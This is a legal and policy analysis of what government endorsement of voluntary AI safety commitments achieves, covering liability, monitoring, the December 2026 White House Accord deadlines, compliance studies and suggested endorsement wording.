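Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, but state consumer laws often let them sue. In 1998 an activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike in California over public statements defending conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that false advertising law could apply to such statements, even though they were part of a public debate. Nike settled for $1.5 million before any court decided whether the statements were false. California voters later changed the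 law so that private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. A subscriber who paid for C's product because of C's claims about audits might meet that test.

It is harder to sue a company over what it leaves unsaid than over what it says. Shoppers in California sued Mars because its chocolate labels did not disclose child labor in the cocoa supply, the abuse that the Harkin-Engel Protocol was meant to end. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the company had no duty to disclose this on the label.

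A hospital whose systems were attacked by criminals using C's model might never have read C's website, so it would probably have to sue for negligence. It could use the pact as evidence that C knew of the danger and considered an audit practicable. It would still have to prove that C owed it a duty of care and that an audit would probably have prevented the attack.

The same hospital would have much more trouble suing a government that endorsed the pact. In the United States, the law that permits injury claims against the federal government excludes claims for negligent or intentional misrepresentation, as the Supreme Court noted when it rejected Richmond's claim. The law also excludes claims over most decisions that involve a policy choice, which would include a decision to rely on voluntary audits.

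English law has no such blanket exclusion for misrepresentation, but its courts rarely hold a public body liable for failing to stop someone else from causing harm. In 2009 Joanna Michael called the emergency services in Wales because her former partner had threatened to kill her. The police gave the call too low a priority, and he murdered her before they arrived. In 2015 the Supreme Court held by five votes to two that the police had owed her no duty of care in negligence, partly because the call handler had not promised her that help would come quickly. Since a direct call for help did not create a duty of care, a press release praising an AI pact is very unlikely to create one.

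A specific assurance could change the result in England. If a ministry told the hospital that ministry inspectors had examined C's model and found it safe to connect to patient records, and the hospital connected it for that reason, the ministry might be liable for a careless statement. The claim would be based on that assurance, so the hospital could bring it even if the ministry had never endorsed the pact.

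## What endorsements achieve in practice and how to word them

States E and W and Organization O owed A and B no legal duty after C broke the pact, and most real endorsers are in the same position. Yet governments keep endorsing AI commitments and chief executives keep attending the ceremonies, so both presumably expect some benefit. An endorsement can bring rivals together, make a broken promise embarrassing, or give officials a reason to check on companies. A government can also make the endorsed promise a condition of public contracts or turn it into law.

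### Convening and publicity

A company that delays a model's release for safety tests may lose customers to one that doesn't. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if all the companies were careful, but each gains by cutting corners when the others don't. A government can help by getting competitors to make the same promise on the same day. At Seoul, the hosts obtained commitments from American developers and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, although China did not sign the governments' declaration there (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

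K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) points out that non-binding instruments attract more participants because they have no built-in consequences for non-compliance. But this means that a long list of signatories is weak evidence of how many intend to comply.

Publicity can put some pressure on signatories to comply, especially when there is a deadline. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Wildeford, writing from Paris, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by that November, more than half of them in 2025. The summits did not prompt all of these, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before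 Seoul.

In November 2025, eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments still had no safety framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps an undated list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* of six signatories without one, including France's Mistral. It lists IBM and Samsung separately because they have published related documents. The commitments set no penalty for missing the deadline, so the main consequence for these companies is appearing on such lists.

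### Monitoring, purchasing and other government powers

The White House announced the 2023 commitments without creating any way to monitor them. Two of the companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, later signed separate memoranda that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models for risk assessments, which the original pledge had not done.

The Trump administration has said it wants to check companies' claims too. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of its AI task force, said in October 2026 that "we're not just going to sit around" waiting for companies to report on themselves. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still verify compliance and pursue enforcement. If the government does this, it will be more politically accountable than a government that only holds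 a ceremony.

Governments could give a voluntary promise legal force without a new law by writing it into purchasing contracts. If an agency's contracts require AI suppliers to hire an outside auditor, a supplier without one is in breach. The American examples so far do not make contracts depend on keeping a joint safety commitment. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) reports that the government's purchasing agency was considering privacy and security standards for contractors whose models process government data. Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* reports that an earlier order restricted federal purchases of "woke" AI.

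A government may also have powers that make its requests hard to refuse. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause saying the order should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Yet Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both obtained the government's approval before releasing their latest models widely, in a process that included threats of export controls.

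A company could reasonably take an endorsement from such a government more seriously than its text requires. But the pressure comes from the export controls, which officials can apply for reasons unrelated to the endorsed commitment. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned, in Engadget's report, that an opaque review process would let an administration block a model for political reasons while claiming to act on security grounds.

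### The deadlines of December 2026

The White House Accord had no deadlines when Trump and the companies signed it. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring. The report is therefore due around the beginning of February 2027.

The task force met the six companies on 3 December. According to *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and its vice chairs Kupor, Emil Michael and Andrew Ferguson attended. The two sides agreed on a timetable, which the White House published that evening. The verbs in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* vary from item to item.

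| Deadline | What each company is to do | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | "agreed to" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed to" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "will aim to" |

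The pledges remain voluntary, and the published terms set no consequence for missing a date. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, meet its own deadline and have no audit for another year. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to cover.

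These dates, like any deadline that applies only to companies, create no new legal duty for the United States, but they make it easier to ask awkward questions. In January a reporter can ask a company for its auditor's name, whereas in September the reporter could ask only whether the company believed in audits. Officials who negotiated the dates will also find it harder to say that compliance is not their concern.

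### How far companies have kept endorsed promises

The most detailed study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), covers the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House. It divides these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores 16 companies, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the team settled the rest by discussion.

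The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The published version by Wang and colleagues also gives an average of 22.9%, but that cannot be right if eleven scored zero and none met more than two of the three indicators.) Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

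Companies scored highest on watermarking and tracing AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models and so passed the relevant tests automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in February 2025 that most of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments had fallen short on at least one part of their promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) later scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

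These scores are lower partly because the standard is higher. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so a median of 18% does not mean that companies broke 82% of their Seoul promises. The study's findings on wording are more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on the frameworks. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so a company that promised only to consider a pause can continue training without breaking its promise.

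Companies also rewrite their promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' frameworks. Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. When companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes. Google DeepMind, for instance, removed the example "2x" from a threshold for AI that substantially accelerates research, while its announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

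The 75% figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added. With those included, weakenings make up a little under half of all material changes. Zhu also used language models for the independent checks of the coding, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. But dropping a promise can hardly embarrass a company if nobody notices.

None of these studies measures the effect of government endorsement, because none compares the companies with similar ones that made the same promises without it. For instance, every company in the White House study reported its models' capabilities, but they might have done so anyway because customers want that information. The early signatories scored higher, but Wang and colleagues suspect that these companies' existing practices already matched the commitments better. New laws also make the more recent figures harder to interpret. The Future of Life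 Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) links the latest, fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, but still finds that the frameworks have "weak teeth". A score of 53% could therefore reflect a large effect of endorsement or none.

### Whether endorsement replaces law or prepares for it

Critics fear that an official ceremony makes a weak promise look stronger and gives politicians an excuse not to legislate. Eastland described the White House Accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules at a time when more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that self-reporting without outside verification is the only accountability mechanism for AI companies' voluntary commitments, and that when one company weakens its standards, the others have a reason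 to follow. The critics' fear has a precedent in the cocoa protocol, which companies accepted to avoid a law and then failed to carry out on time.

On the other side, Wildeford notes that airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily before regulators made them compulsory, and by then people knew which practices worked. Voluntary practice can also influence courts, which often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether one was negligent. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but said that regulation would have to accompany them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

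The best evidence for the optimists is that the safety framework, the main product of Seoul, now has a place in law. California requires large developers to publish one and to justify any material change within 30 days. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign its safety chapter to have a framework. But disclosure of changes did not improve after California's law took effect in January 2026. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to prove much either way.

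Endorsement seems to help legislators who already want to act by giving them documents and practices to build on. It does little to persuade a government that opposes regulation, and may give it something to offer instead. The wording of a text can suggest whether it is a step toward law or a substitute for it. In 2023 the companies said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, which at least treats the pledge as temporary. The 2026 Accord's tentative line about codifying its steps makes it look more like a substitute, although the task force's report could still recommend legislation. A law might change who oversees the auditors. Representative Ro Khanna wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News' *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*.

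### What happens when the government changes

The executive order that followed the 2023 commitments used the Defense Production Act to make developers report safety tests to the Commerce Department. SC Media's *4 takeaways from Biden administration's update to AI security goals* reported that companies had to comply by January 2024. Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that his administration spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety efforts.

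The voluntary commitments outlasted the compulsory rule because the companies had made them, which left Trump nothing to repeal. But a pledge to the White House has less effect when officials there stop asking about it. They took an interest again in 2026, when more capable models alarmed them, and the administration that had dropped Biden's approach produced its own voluntary accord.

The endorsement survived a change of governing party more easily in Britain. A Conservative government announced the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and lost power that July. The Labour government kept the announcement online and had added new signatories to the government's list by February 2025.

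American support for summit declarations has depended on their content. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025 but joined more than 80 countries in a non-binding declaration at New Delhi a year later. MeriTalk reports that the New Delhi text stresses "industry-led voluntary measures", which suited the administration's views.

A new government can lawfully ignore its predecessor's endorsements, but not its predecessor's treaties or binding declarations. Companies that plan to spend money because of an endorsement should therefore ask whether they would still do so if the other party won the next election.

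### A scale of wordings

No court has ranked the verbs governments use to back AI commitments, so we have to infer their effects from older cases on treaties, guarantees and promises. In the table, we assume that State E applies each phrase to the three-company pact and adds nothing else.

| E's words | Likely legal effect | To be bound, add | To stay free, add |
|---|---|---|---|
| "takes note of" | None, and not even approval | A separate promise, since this verb cannot carry one | Usually nothing |
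| "welcomes" | Approval without a duty | A sentence beginning "E will", with a specific act and date | A statement that E is not a party |
| "endorses" | Stronger approval without a duty, though it may help to show that E knew of the risks | The same kind of sentence | A disclaimer, and a list of the paragraphs that E endorses |
| "will monitor" | Possibly a duty to monitor, but probably too vague to enforce, and no responsibility for what C does | What E will check, how often, and who receives the results | "intends to", and a disclaimer |
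| "undertakes to ensure" | Probably a duty, if E had authority and the setting was formal | Whether E owes its best efforts or the result, and to whom | A weaker verb, because a disclaimer would contradict this one |
| "guarantees" | Anything from nothing to C's full liability | The trigger, the maximum sum, the beneficiary and the forum | The word "moral", and a statement that E owes nothing if a company defaults |

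"Takes note" is the safest phrase for a government with doubts. In 2001 the UN General Assembly decided that, in its own resolutions, the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The choice between "welcomes" and "endorses" matters more politically than legally, since neither word specifies anything the endorser must do.

"Will monitor" changes this, because E is now promising to do something itself and could fail to do it. "Undertakes" is stronger still. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case, the International Court of Justice said that the word ordinarily means to give a formal promise. As with State G, "ensure" leaves open whether E has promised adequate efforts or the result.

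Of the possible endorsement verbs, "guarantees" has the least predictable effect, even though it sounds the strongest. A government should therefore avoid using it on its own, whether or not it wants to be bound.

### Drafting for a duty or against one

An endorser that wants to be bound should name the actor, the act, the trigger, the beneficiary and the forum. E could write the following:

> The Government of E will inspect any data center on its territory within 14 days of learning that a party has begun training there without the required audit. E owes this duty to States W and X, either of which may submit a dispute to binding arbitration. E intends this paragraph to be legally binding.

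E would break this promise if it didn't send its inspectors, but C's training a model would not by itself put E in breach. If E wants A and B to have a claim as well, it should name them as beneficiaries and give them a forum that companies can use. A promise to pay also needs a maximum sum and, in many countries, the legislature's approval. An international organization should cite the rule that lets the relevant organ make the promise. Any endorser should say how and when the duty ends, or a later government may have trouble withdrawing from it.

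An endorser that does not want to be bound can be much briefer:

> E welcomes this pact. E is not a party to it, accepts no obligation under it in international or national law, and is not responsible for any company's performance.

E's minister should sign in a separate block headed "Endorsed by", preferably on a separate page. If the White House had put Trump's name under such a heading, journalists would probably have agreed on how many signatories the Accord has. E should also check that no other paragraph says what E "shall" do, and the minister should avoid adding specific promises in later speeches. No disclaimer will excuse a false statement or end E's duties of due diligence.

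A government that wants its endorsement to have some effect, but will not take responsibility for the companies' conduct, could promise to publish information. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, for example after six months. Zhu wants them to list every material change to a framework and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Endorsing the pact would not allow E to require either, but E could promise to publish, every 1 March, which companies had and had not supplied such reports. This would require little more than an official's time, and C would know in advance that its name would appear on the list.
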